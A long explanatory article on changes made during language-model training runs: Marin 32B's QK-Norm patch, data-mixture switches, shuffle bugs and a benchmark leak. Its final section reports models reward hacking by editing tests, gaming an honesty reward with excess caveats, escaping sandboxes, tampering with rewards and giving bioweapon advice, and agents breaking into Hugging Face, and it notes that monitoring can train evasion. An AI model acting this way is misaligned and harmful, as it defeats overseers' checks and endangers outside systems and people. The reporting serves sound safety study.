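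A plateau in the learning rate also makes it easy to change the rate by judgement during the run. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a small model for European languages, trained for 715,000 steps. The team held the rate at 0.0025 for 40,000 steps, then cut it to 0.0005 because performance was improving more slowly. About 94% of the run was therefore at a fifth of the peak rate or less. The paper describes this as one schedule, but the reason for the cut suggests that the team decided on it during the run, after seeing the results.

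### Marin 32B from the first spikes to the new network

Marin made every type of change in a single run while training its 32-billion-parameter model. The model started with an architecture modelled on Meta's Llama 3, with the same width and depth as OLMo 2 32B. Its loss spiked much more often than the 8B model's had, but recovered quickly each time. Outside advice ranged from reassurance to warnings that the run was doomed. Marin wrote in a June 2025 post that the team carried on because the model was well ahead of the team's other runs for the same amount of computation. The team conceded that the data and batch size were different too.

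At about step 56,400, after 1.9 trillion tokens, the team lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2. Spikes had typically followed steps with a gradient norm far above the usual 0.2, and they continued after the change.

At about step 72,200, after 2.4 trillion tokens, the team began capping the size of updates after AdamW's rescaling. The software tracked the size of the last 128 updates and shrank any update more than two standard deviations above their average. According to Marin's retrospective, update sizes always jumped before the gradient norm did, so this cap would act before the gradient norm jumped. On the advice of a researcher who had worked on OLMo, the team also had the software skip steps with unusually large updates. If the sizes followed a bell curve, a healthy run would cross the two-deviation limit about once in 44 steps, so rules like these also interfere with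 ordinary training. The update cap did not stop the spikes either, though the team thinks it may have made them milder.

The team then accidentally switched off the update cap for part of the period between about steps 74,000 and 80,000, which it believes may have contributed to the worse instability that followed. Around step 80,000 the loss rose again, and this time it did not return to its previous level. The rise was small in absolute terms, but a loss that settles at a higher level means the model has lost something it had learned.

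The team tried several times to save the run without changing the network, each time from around step 80,000. Skipping the step that triggered the spike did not work. The team then rebuilt the optimizer state offline, including the record of past updates that the update cap needs, so that the cap would work properly from the first step after the restart. Training was stable for a few thousand steps after this restart, which the team called "necromancy", and then the spikes returned. The team also replaced AdamW with Muon at a learning rate of 0.002, about three times the old peak. The loss looked better for a while, partly because the new optimizer was still warming up. It spiked slightly later than it had under AdamW and eventually climbed steadily.

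These failures suggested that the cause lay in the weights and the network itself. The restart did not last even with a working cap, so the accidental switch-off was probably not the whole problem. Muon did no better than AdamW, which suggested that the optimizer was not at fault either, although the team had no time to tune Muon and regards that test as unfinished.

The team then added QK-Norm, the standard precaution against growing attention logits. The network computes each of these logits, or scores, from the current token's query vector q and an earlier token's key vector k:

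s = q·k / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector, 128 in this network. QK-Norm rescales both vectors first:

x → γ × x / √(mean of x²)

Here γ is a set of multipliers that the network learns. While they equal 1, every vector has a length of √128, and no score can exceed √128, or about 11.3, whatever the weights are. The multipliers can grow, so scores can still pass this limit, but sudden growth in the weights no longer directly increases the scores.

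The change in effect replaced a Llama-type architecture with that of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has the same structure plus QK-Norm. The team loaded the weights from step 80,000, kept the optimizer state and re-warmed the learning rate over 1,000 steps. The word embeddings and feed-forward layers kept what they had learned, while the attention layers had to adapt to the new way of computing attention scores.

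The loss jumped when training resumed and returned to its old level after about 10 billion tokens, or 6.5 billion according to the June post. That is 200 to 300 steps, when the learning rate was still at 20% to 30% of its peak, so the low rate made part of that recovery easy. The longer record is better evidence. The model trained for another 80,000 steps, or 2.68 trillion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. Re-warming the learning rate cannot explain this, because it was over after the first 1,000 steps. This is only one run, but the contrast between its two halves is about as sharp as an uncontrolled comparison can give.

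### Patching against restarting

Restarting with QK-Norm from the first step would have discarded 2.68 trillion tokens of training, 42% of the 6.44 trillion used to train the finished model. The patch required about 10 billion tokens of recovery and a few short failed attempts.

A simple calculation shows why teams try patches first. Suppose a team has spent s tokens, a patch costs c tokens to test, and it works with probability p. If the patch fails, the team restarts anyway. The expected loss is c + (1 − p) × s with the patch and s without it, so the patch is worth trying whenever

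p > c / s

If Marin's test had used 3,000 steps, or about 0.1 trillion tokens, a 4% chance of success would have justified it. The team reasoned similarly at the time: "Worst case, it blows up and we eventually throw it out." Labour was also a consideration. Google reports that on most days that summer, one researcher kept the run going, mostly while working on other projects.

The calculation leaves out the quality of the result. The patched model spent its first 2.68 trillion tokens with one type of attention and the rest with another, so it may be worse than a model that had QK-Norm throughout. Nobody trained such a model, so the size of any loss is unknown. The nearest comparison is OLMo 2 32B, which has the same width and depth. On the 19 tests that Marin ran, the patched model averaged 65.2, OLMo 2 32B averaged 63.2 and Qwen 2.5 32B averaged 68.1. The three had different training data,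 and Marin's final stages used a revised mixture, so the scores show that the patch did no great harm, but a small loss is still possible.

The patch was also possible only because QK-Norm can be inserted between existing weights. A new tokenizer would have made the learned embeddings meaningless, and a wider network would have needed weights that did not exist.

The Marin team concludes that changes during a run can work and expects to need them whenever it trains at a new size, but it says it should have tested QK-Norm earlier. It had considered adding QK-Norm before launch but left it out because its 8B model and trial runs with 22 and 70 billion parameters had been stable without it. The 70B trial was larger than the final model, so size alone didn't cause the spikes. A slow build-up over trillions of tokens is a more likely cause, and a short trial would miss it. The team also notes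 that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so better-tuned settings might also have prevented the spikes.

### Runs that report no loss spikes

If QK-Norm or something like it prevents spikes, a team that includes it from the start should have less to repair. Some teams report stable runs, often because they had learned from earlier failures.

The Allen Institute changed its training recipe for OLMo 2 because of problems with its previous model, OLMo-0424. That model had sudden jumps in the loss and, more often, in the gradient norm, which also crept upwards over the whole run. Larger models had more of these jumps, and the institute concluded that training at larger scales would become impossible. Before training OLMo 2, it removed documents with long repeated sequences, simplified the starting values of the weights, chose a different normalisation method,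 and normalised the output of each sub-layer instead of its input. All four changes were in place when the OLMo 2 run began. The institute had found them by training the earlier model and running experiments in between.

A clean record is also more informative for a long run than a short one. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil-language model, reports that both stages ran once without a restart, in a run of 50 billion tokens. Marin 32B had trained on almost 40 times as many tokens before its team first tightened the gradient cap.

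Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, is a better test, because its run covered 17 trillion tokens and finished with no loss spikes. Arcee, the company that led the project, designed for stability from the start because its GPU time was limited. The design included a gating mechanism in the attention layers that seems to reduce spikes, QK-Norm, and starting values close to those Takase and colleagues recommend.

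The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes how the first few runs failed. They began well, but the network then sent more and more tokens to a few of its experts, until some experts collapsed and the loss stopped improving. The team lowered the learning rate, stopped applying weight decay to the normalisation layers and made those layers less sensitive to rounding. Each change helped for a time, but then the same failure returned. Counting loss spikes would have missed this failure, because the loss flattened instead of jumping.

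With little time left, the team made six changes at once:

1. It replaced the rule that spreads tokens across experts. The old rule nudged each expert up or down by a fixed amount at every step, so it could never settle. The new one makes smaller nudges as the imbalance shrinks.
2. It went back from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in the linear layers.
3. It decided to add z-loss, a penalty on large output logits.
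4. It added a second penalty, on uneven use of the experts within a single sequence.
5. It raised the number of initial layers without experts from three to six.
6. It stopped tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence.

After these changes, the experts stayed balanced for the rest of training. The team ran no tests to separate the effects, so it does not know which changes mattered. The fifth change altered the structure of the network, which would have been hard to add to the old weights. So what the team did with Trinity Large was closer to a restart than to a patch, and it happened early enough to be affordable.

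The successful run needed a correction too. Because of a bug, the z-loss had no effect at first, and the largest output logits kept growing. A common form of the penalty is

λ × (ln Σ exp zⱼ)²

where the zⱼ are the logits and λ sets the strength. The team had planned a λ of 0.0001. When it switched the penalty on partway through the run, values above 0.000001 destabilised the network, so it settled on that hundredfold weaker setting, which stopped the logits from growing. The formula suggests why the planned value no longer worked. If the logarithm had drifted to 100, for example, the planned λ would have added 1.0 to the loss, about as much as the prediction error itself, while the weaker setting would have added 0.01. A penalty that is harmless from the first step can be a shock to a network that has trained for weeks without it.

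The team also raised the batch size by a third after 4.9 trillion tokens, to train faster. Shortly before the last phase of the data, it changed how the software mixes documents into batches. It had developed the new method during the run and chose not to save it for the next model. None of these changes shows up as a spike in the loss curve.

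## Changing the training data partway through

During the run, Trinity Large's engineers changed how the software mixed documents, but they had scheduled the switches between data mixtures in advance. A scheduled switch is part of the training plan, but if a team decides on a switch during the run, as Marin's 8B team did when it ran short of text, that is an intervention. Repairing faulty data is also an intervention, and one such repair led Marin's 32B team to discard a whole stage of training. Planned and improvised switches can look the same in the training log, so telling them apart takes evidence of when the team decided.

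### How engineers change a mixture

The loader, the program that feeds text to the processors, keeps each data source separate. It draws each sequence from source i with a set probability wᵢ, the source's sampling weight. Engineers change the mixture by editing these weights, and later batches use the new values.

The weights also determine how often the model reads the same text. Over a stretch of T tokens, a source that holds Nᵢ tokens is read this many times:

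passes = wᵢ × T / Nᵢ

Marin 8B's training started with 92.6% of tokens coming from DCLM Baseline, a filtered web collection. After 3.78 trillion tokens of training, about 3.5 trillion had come from DCLM, and the team was running low on text it had not yet used.

A new mixture changes the training loss even if the network stays the same, because the loss is a weighted average over the sources:

loss = Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ

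*Daedalus-150M* (Koutsiaris, 2026), a paper on a small model for ordinary computer processors, reports that a comparison model trained on 5 billion tokens had a loss of 0.58 bits per byte on Python code and 1.08 on broadly filtered web text. Moving ten percentage points of the training mixture from that web text to code would lower the average loss by about 0.05 even if the model learned nothing. Engineers therefore need held-out text or benchmarks to judge a change in the mixture.

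Engineers often introduce new data gradually. When Marin 8B moved to Nemotron-CC, a web collection from NVIDIA, the data loader mixed the old and new sources for 2,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens, sampling each roughly in proportion to its size. Over the same steps, the team raised the learning rate linearly from 0.00017 to 0.0017, reversing a recent tenfold cut that would have slowed learning from the new text. The team had expected a large loss spike. The loss did jump, but it then settled slightly below its level before the cut.

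### Trinity Large's scheduled switches

DatologyAI, a data-curation company, prepared 20 trillion tokens for Trinity Large in three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion. Later phases contained more code, mathematics and science, and better examples of each kind of text. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens in the same ratio, so the phases were about 11, 3.4 and 2.6 trillion tokens long. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* marks both switches on the loss curve, and neither caused a loss spike.

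It is less clear when the team shortened the run from 20 trillion tokens to 17 trillion. A late cut would probably have shortened only the last phase. Because all three phases shrank in proportion, the team presumably decided before the first phase ended, and perhaps before the run began.

The second switch coincided with the unplanned change to the loader. The old method continued a long document into the next sequences of the same batch, which could skew the batch towards that document's subject. The new one keeps thousands of documents open on each GPU and fills each sequence by picking open documents at random and continuing each from where it last stopped.

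To measure the effect, Arcee's team compared the highest loss among the small groups of sequences that make up a batch with the batch's average loss. In a small experiment, the new loader cut this gap by 46%, a factor of about 1.9. In the main run, the gap shrank by a factor of 4.23. The larger gain could be due to the size of the run or to the new data, which arrived at almost the same time. The team acknowledges that the data change makes a direct comparison difficult.

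### The five phases of Marin 8B

The phases of Marin's 8B training run "were not planned in advance". The team named them after animals and only later described them as a series. In two of the phases, which Marin calls cooldowns, the learning rate fell while the model trained on more carefully selected data, as in mid-training.

| Phase | Tokens (trillion) | Data | Learning rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
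| Kestrel | 0 to 2.7 | 92.6% DCLM Baseline, 6.1% code, 1.3% mathematical text | 0.001, with regular short dips | the best public mixture the team knew at launch |
| Ocelot | 2.7 to 3.78 | the same | 0.0017, constant | a larger TPU machine became available |
| Jellyfish (first cooldown) | 3.78 to 4.78 | 70% selected web text and code, 30% papers, mathematics and reference text | fell from 0.0017 to 0.00017 | DCLM text was running low |
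| Phoenix | 4.78 to 11.1 | Nemotron-CC and code | rose to 0.0017, then constant | the team had more time for training |
| Starling (second cooldown) | 11.1 to 12.75 | 70% Nemotron-CC, 30% selected sources | fell from 0.0017 to 0.000017, then constant | time was running out |

The token range for Marin's Starling phase implies a length of 1.65 trillion tokens, but the description of the phase gives 1.34 trillion, or 80,000 steps. The difference of 0.31 trillion is about the length of a final stretch at the lowest learning rate, from 12.4 to 12.7 trillion tokens, so the range probably includes that stretch. The retrospective also gives two figures for the increase in batch size in Ocelot, 50% and threefold. Threefold is more likely, because the team raised the learning rate by the square root of three to match.

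Only 30% of the model's training used the launch mixture, and about half took place during the Phoenix phase. Nemotron-CC, the main data source from Phoenix onwards, was not in the launch mixture, but the team had always intended to add data sets as they became ready.

Some changes were corrections. During the Ocelot run, the team noticed that the network still encoded word positions with settings from Llama 2 instead of Llama 3, and switched to the Llama 3 settings. The loss then spiked briefly, which the team attributes to the correction but did not investigate.

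### Trial runs from a checkpoint

Before the first cooldown, Marin's team tested candidate data in short trial runs, which the Allen Institute calls microannealing. They copied a mostly trained checkpoint and lowered the learning rate over a short run, with about 70% of the text from the old mixture and 30% from the candidate source. A control run used only the old mixture. Lowering the rate matters because weights keep jittering at a high rate, and the loss this adds could hide small differences between sources.

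Contrary to expectations, adding text from sources with a reputation for quality, such as arXiv and Wikipedia, didn't raise benchmark scores, though it lowered the loss on similar held-out text. The Marin team suspects that the ordinary web contains more multiple-choice questions and similar patterns, which prepare a model for tests in that format. The team then added FLAN, Google's large collection of instruction examples, to every trial. The best mixture was 70% old data, 15% FLAN and 15% selected text. A mixture with 30% FLAN and no selected text did worse than the control.

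The team did not follow these results closely. For Jellyfish, it kept the selected sources but left out FLAN, because its templates looked repetitive. It also left out the synthetic mathematics from Dolmino, the Allen Institute's mid-training mixture, and later called that decision a mistake. Further trials started from the end of Jellyfish and kept the learning rate low. Adding the mathematics raised the score on GSM8K from 50.9 to 61.1 and on MATH, a harder set of problems, from 18.4 to 21.1. Adding FLAN barely changed the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which went from 65.3 to 65.1.

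Both sources went into Starling anyway. The finished model scored 61.3 on GSM8K, almost the same as the trial, although it had trained on about 8 trillion more tokens. On that test, a small amount of suitable text late in training probably mattered more than the extra training. But a short trial can't show what a data set does over trillions of tokens. If a team picks the best of many trials, luck will also partly determine which one it picks.

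Marin's model did not respond well to supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses examples of good answers. The team suspected that the learning rate had ended too high, so in another set of trials it continued training from the end of Jellyfish, lowering the rate to a tenth of its value. The training loss then slowly rose. Resetting the optimizer state and removing weight decay didn't help. The team tracked the size of the weights throughout the network and found that those in the output layer were growing out of control. Adding z-loss, the penalty on large output logits that Trinity Large's engineers also used, fixed this, so Starling included it from its first step.

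### K2-Horizon's second phase

The K2 Team changed the training data mixture for the flagship model in *K2-Horizon* once during pre-training, between phases 1 and 2. The new mixture had more web text, more synthetic text that reasons about code, and less source code. The team carried over only the weights, discarding the optimizer state. It then raised the learning rate from almost zero to its previous peak over 1,000 steps and restarted the step counter at one.

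Discarding the optimizer state probably did little harm. Its averages cover only the last ten to twenty steps at the K2 settings, so the optimizer could rebuild them while the updates were still tiny. Marin kept the optimizer state through every transition of the 8B run, and those also went smoothly.

The effect of the new data is hard to measure. The average loss jumped at the switch, but the K2 Team warns that losses in the two phases are not directly comparable because the data differ. The team also didn't run its benchmark tests during phase 1, so its results include no comparison of the model before and after the switch. Outsiders could still make one by testing the checkpoints the team released from every stage.

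The K2 Team probably expected to change the data, but it can't have fixed the new mixture at launch, because it started the flagship "before all data pipelines were finalized". It later chose the phase-2 mixture so that the flagship's text as a whole would match the mixture of its smaller models. The team may have settled the total length of the run earlier. When it chose the flagship's batch size, it compared the run's budget of 15.1 trillion tokens with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek had used for V3. If that was the budget at launch, the run was less than half finished at the end of phase 1, and the team always intended to continue. It is unclear whether the team had also set a date for the switch.

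To make the overall mixture match, the K2 Team had to overcorrect. Phase 1 was 46.7% of pre-training and phase 2 was 53.3%. The smaller models' mixture contained roughly 33% web text. If phase 1 had contained 25%, a figure chosen only for illustration, phase 2 would have needed

(33 − 0.467 × 25) / 0.533 ≈ 40%

The totals would match, but the flagship would have been trained on its web text later in training than the smaller models were, and the order may matter too.

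The smaller models' mixture came from a forecast. The K2 Team compared three candidates, one heavy on web text, one on mathematics and one on instruction-style data. For each, it trained 33 small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted curves that relate the loss to model size and training length. It then used a second set of fitted models to convert the predicted losses into benchmark scores. In actual runs at 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mixture averaged 40.5 and the web-heavy one 36.6. The order was reversed in the forecast for 31.2 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, with 55.1 for the instruction-heavy mixture and 57.4 for the web-heavy one.

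The team followed the forecast, even though it extrapolated to a model about 20 times larger and a run about 340 times longer than any used in the fits. The team reports no full-size run with a rejected mixture to test the result. The forecast also assumed a single mixture throughout training, whereas the flagship was trained on two. But the predicted gap between the best and worst candidates was only about two points, so the exact shares in phase 2 probably made a modest difference to the flagship's scores.

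### Marin 32B's abandoned stage

Marin 32B trained without loss spikes after the switch to QK-Norm, and by step 160,000 it had completed one pass through Nemotron-CC. The team then ran Bison, a cooldown modelled on Starling, for 32,000 steps and 1.07 trillion tokens. Bison had two faults, one in its training data and one in the order of that data.

Marin noticed the first fault when its model scored about 22 points lower on GSM8K than the weakest of the models the team compared it with. GSM8K test questions had leaked into the training data through the Dolmino bundle that supplied the mathematics data, and this caused the low score. The team had updated its software to drop the file, but the training cluster still held a cached copy of the old version.

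A leak normally raises a score. But the leaked solutions lacked the calculator annotations in Marin's standard version of the test, and Marin believes the model had learned to expect the questions without them. The model did much better with prompts in the Allen Institute's format, which matched the leaked text. Marin's explanation fits the evidence, although the model also did poorly on MATH, where the team had no sign of a leak. If the formats had matched, the leak would probably have raised the score, and the team might have mistaken the increase for progress.

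The second fault was in the shuffle. A loader should visit the blocks of a data set in an order that looks random, but a list of random positions for trillions of tokens takes up a lot of memory. Marin's loader calculated each position instead:

p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N

Here x counts the draws, N is the number of blocks, and a and b are fixed whole numbers. If a and N have no common factor, the formula selects every block exactly once. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With a = 1, the loader reads the blocks in their original order, and with a = 9 it starts at 0 and then reads backwards from 9.

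The same thing happens on a larger scale whenever a is very small or very close to N. With a million blocks and a = 7, a thousand consecutive draws come from the same 0.7% of the data. If neighbouring blocks hold similar text, the model trains on one kind of text for a while and then another. Marin's loader drew a fixed share from each source, which had kept the overall mixture steady in earlier runs but did not affect the order within a source.

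Near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a different level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. Damage to the network would have changed both losses, so the team concluded that the data loader had reached a different part of the data.

It went back to step 160,000 and ran the stage again as Mantis, for the same number of steps and with the same learning-rate schedule. This time the loader used a Feistel network, a method that splits the binary digits of x into two halves, L and R, and scrambles them over several rounds. In its standard form, each round is

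L′ = R, R′ = L ⊕ F(R, k)

where F is a scrambling function, k is a key that changes from round to round, and ⊕ compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ. Because each round can be undone (R is L′, and L is R′ ⊕ F(L′, k)), no two draws produce the same position. Neighbouring values of x still end up far apart.

For Mantis, the team also replaced the Dolmino mathematics with MegaMath, another collection of mathematical text. Around step 174,000, it added educational Python code. These are some of the scores, with OLMo 2 32B for comparison:

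| Test | Bison | Mantis | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 29.3 | 42.7 | 23.8 |
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| MATH | 10.4 | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| MMLU | 72.9 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 82.4 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 | 63.2 |

Mantis was better on most tests, but nobody can say how much each fix contributed. Its 14.4-point gain on GSM8K combines the effects of the new shuffle, the new data and any interaction between them, and comparing two runs can't separate these. The team would have needed two more runs, one with only the new shuffle and one with only the new data. Each would have used another 1.07 trillion tokens, and together they would have used a third as many as the finished model's 6.44 trillion.

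Besides removing the leak, the data fix raised the share of mathematical text from about 5% in the Bison mixture to 15% in the Mantis mixture, so the GSM8K gain may simply come from training on more mathematics. The HumanEval result is even harder to explain, because the new mathematics included text with code and the Python data was added partway through. Marin notes that the held-out loss improved on every kind of text, not only code, which suggests that the better shuffle helped generally. The shift in the training loss also disappeared, most likely because the shuffle changed. Neither observation shows how much of the benchmark gain came from the shuffle.

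The rollback discarded more than seven times as many tokens as the deepest rollback on K2-Horizon's flagship. It was also a different kind of rollback, because Bison was stable and had reached its planned end. The team chose which branch to keep based on scores and data quality.

A search for test questions before training might have caught the leak. The K2 Team scanned its data for text that shared eight-token sequences with benchmark questions, and removed 88,625 documents from 30 data sets. About 85% of the matches were with MMLU or its harder version, MMLU-Pro. The method misses paraphrased or translated questions. It is unclear whether the flagship's first phase used text that had been searched this way, since that run began before all the data pipelines were ready.

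### How Daedalus-150M drifted from its target

A data mixture can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Koutsiaris trained Daedalus-150M, which has 160 million parameters, on 59.9 billion tokens from a corpus of 16.9 billion, an average of about three and a half passes over the corpus. To limit repetition, he capped every source at four passes and gave the shares that capped sources could not fill to sources with text left.

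Some targets were impossible from the start. A collection of everyday conversations was meant to supply 2% of the tokens, or 1.2 billion, but it contained only about 400,000. To meet the target, the model would have had to read the collection roughly 3,000 times. The cap prevented this, so the collection supplied almost nothing.

Koutsiaris had set a limit on the total drift before training. He measured it by adding up the gaps between the actual share rᵢ and the target share tᵢ of every source, in percentage points:

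D = Σ |rᵢ − tᵢ|

The limit on D was 10.0, and the finished run came to 10.42. D counts each misplaced token twice, because every point that one source loses goes to another, so about 5.2% of the tokens, or 3.1 billion, came from a different source than planned. Koutsiaris also gives the largest deviation of any single source as 0.24 points. Deviations that size across ten sources could add up to 2.4 at most, so 10.42 and 0.24 can't have been measured against the same target.

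The figure would have been 9.94 without an interruption late in training. The run resumed from a checkpoint and took its last 4.8 billion tokens from a copy of the corpus that was 0.42 billion tokens smaller. The loader also lost its position in the data and started a new pass, so the model trained on some documents more often than intended and missed others. The optimizer state was lost too, as in K2-Horizon's second phase, but here the loss was accidental and nobody re-warmed the learning rate. The rate had already fallen to less than a fifth of its peak, and Koutsiaris considers the effect mild.

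Most of the drift therefore came from the cap, a rule Koutsiaris had chosen himself, and he could have calculated much of it before launch from the sizes of the sources. The interruption added only 0.48 points, but that was enough to push the drift over the limit. The model still scored 47.3 on its five-test benchmark, well above the target of 42.2 he had set before training. He says that if the model ever turns out weaker than this comparison suggests, the drift could explain it.

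## Stopping or altering a run because of how the model behaves

A spike in the loss or a drift in the data mixture shows up in the training log, but misconduct, such as cheating on tasks or breaking into other computers, usually doesn't, so a run can look healthy while the problem gets worse. In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both disclosed that they had stopped or altered training because of how a model behaved. The public can't check these accounts against the companies' logs.

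### Why the training curves look normal

The loss is an average, so a bad habit that appears in one answer out of hundreds barely changes it. Much misconduct also develops during reinforcement learning, where software scores the model's attempts at tasks and there is no fixed text to predict. Engineers call a task, with its tools and scoring rule, an environment, and a run draws on a mix of many environments. In the simplest form of this training, each attempt changes the weights by the rule

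w ← w + η × (R − b) × ∇ ln p

Here R is the attempt's score, b is the average score on such tasks, and p is the probability the model gave to that attempt. The last term is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. Any attempt that scores above average becomes more likely, no matter how it got the score.

Suppose honest attempts at a coding task pass the tests 40% of the time, and attempts that edit the tests always pass. If 1% of attempts edit the tests, the average score is 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.406. The advantage (R − b), which is an attempt's score minus this average, is then 0.594 for attempts that edit the tests and averages −0.006 for honest ones. Training therefore makes editing the tests more common, and the average score climbs towards 1.0, which looks like progress. If the task has no honest solution, training rewards only editing the tests.

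Engineers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent, a model that acts through software tools, that had to recreate a software package. It exploited an unknown vulnerability in the testing interface to copy the original code into its answer, and received a high reward.

Developers have to look for such behaviour, mostly with automated classifiers that read the model's transcripts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the company's monitoring tools back to Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking Anthropic did not detect until late in training.

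### Removing a task, altering a reward or going back

Once reviewers find a fault, the developer can remove the environment that reinforces it, which works like setting a data source's sampling weight to zero. This stops further reinforcement, but the model may keep the habit unless something else in the training mix scores it badly. Changing the reward can make the habit less common, although the model may find an unwanted way to satisfy the new rule too. Resuming from a checkpoint saved before the habit appeared removes it, along with everything else the model has learned since.

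Returning to an earlier checkpoint is rarely enough to fix a model's behaviour. After a loss spike, the K2 Team could rerun the same recipe and hope that training would go slightly differently. But if the reward favours a shortcut, the model will probably learn it again, so the developer also has to change the environments.

Engineers can make some of these changes without stopping the run. In *EAU*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 7 billion parameters to help a simulated user over several turns of conversation. A coding agent read the logs and transcripts at fixed intervals. It could add rewards for partial progress, revise the simulated user's rules or adjust the training settings, and the software applied each change to the live run after a check. Some faults needed offline repairs, so the agent restarted the first three runs. In a later run, it repeated and reversed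 its changes to see which ones mattered. This test uses few resources but is imperfect, because reversing a reward does not undo what the model learned from it.

Cai and colleagues report overall scores about 15% higher than the best rival method's. Their agent also used what it had learned in earlier runs, so the gain didn't come only from changes made during a run. The models were far smaller than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

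### Anthropic's rollback and OpenAI's goblins

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, a habit that had spread from environments that mentioned a reviewer to tasks that did not. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Engineers resumed training from a checkpoint that predated both habits and changed the environments to keep the model from relearning them.

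This was a mid-run intervention by any definition. Anthropic doesn't say how long the run was or how often the two habits appeared before and after the changes, so it is unclear what share of the training it discarded and how well the changes worked.

OpenAI found a milder fault much later. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company eventually noticed that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

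OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour the outputs with creature words. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was on, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit, especially where the model's own outputs became fine-tuning examples.

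In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy setting. OpenAI does not report restarting or correcting that run. It added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex, which discourages the habit in that product but does not change the model's weights. A verbal tic hardly justifies repeating a run, and OpenAI might have reacted differently to a dangerous habit.

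### Removing faulty environments

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It reinstated them only after repairs, and owners had to have each repaired environment recertified before it could enter another training run. Some flawed environments still stayed in training longer because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

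To see what such environments can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real ones that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had judged exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated environment, tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that exploitable environments can cause serious misconduct, but weaker evidence about ordinary runs, in which flawed environments are a small part of a much larger mix.

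Developers cannot always trace a fault to a faulty environment. Anthropic later assessed incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. One problem was that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, so Anthropic searched its training data for the source. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but these did not become more common as training went on, and it identified no single cause. Adding environments that train good conduct reduced the tendency on a test held out from training. A developer can therefore reduce a behaviour without knowing its cause, but it then has less assurance that the behaviour will not return.

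### The pauses of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running mainly on an internal research model escaped an isolated environment during a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing network settings, had become more common during a run that contributed to this model, and that the training had reinforced it. OpenAI had improved its detection software using what it learned from the incident, so the software it had during the run might have missed some of this. The company quarantined the model's weights and did not try to repair it.

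OpenAI also stopped other runs, citing the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic stopped part of its training after the incidents with its own models. The table shows what each company paused and changed, based on the same three posts from August and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

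| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | higher-risk environments for unreleased models, for several weeks |
| Isolation | stronger barriers around programs that run model-written code, and tighter limits on internet access | stronger barriers for high-risk security evaluations |
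| Monitoring | detectors on the model's internal activity at every token, backed by automated investigators | a classifier for attempts to probe or escape the environment |
| Tasks and rewards | reward models that better detect unsafe behaviour, and more training in honesty | manual review of some environments before they return |
| Still on hold when the company reported | some smaller experimental runs (1 September) | some high-risk environments (31 August) |

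Pausing a run and resuming it from the same checkpoint with the same settings has almost no effect on the finished model. Tighter isolation can change the model, because in reinforcement learning the training data comes from the model's interactions with its environment. If an agent can raise its score by escaping to the internet, training will favour doing so, and blocking that route removes those escapes from the training data.

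Monitoring can also change the model, sometimes for the worse. If software ends every attempt it flags and gives it a low score, the model can improve its score either by behaving well or by avoiding detection. Anthropic modified its classifier to avoid encouraging evasion, but it hasn't published how. OpenAI's monitoring alerts staff, who must pause the activity in the most severe cases unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as running the models under observation.

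The new rewards are the most direct change to the recipe. OpenAI is extending its use of graders that score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. They reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent that makes an honest attempt at an impossible task can then earn some reward, which reduces its incentive to take the shortcut.

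It is unclear whether OpenAI's largest run had begun when the company put it on hold. On 18 August the company called it a planned run that remained on hold, and on 1 September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run "that was previously paused". If the run had not begun, OpenAI only delayed its start and improved the recipe, rather than intervening mid-run.

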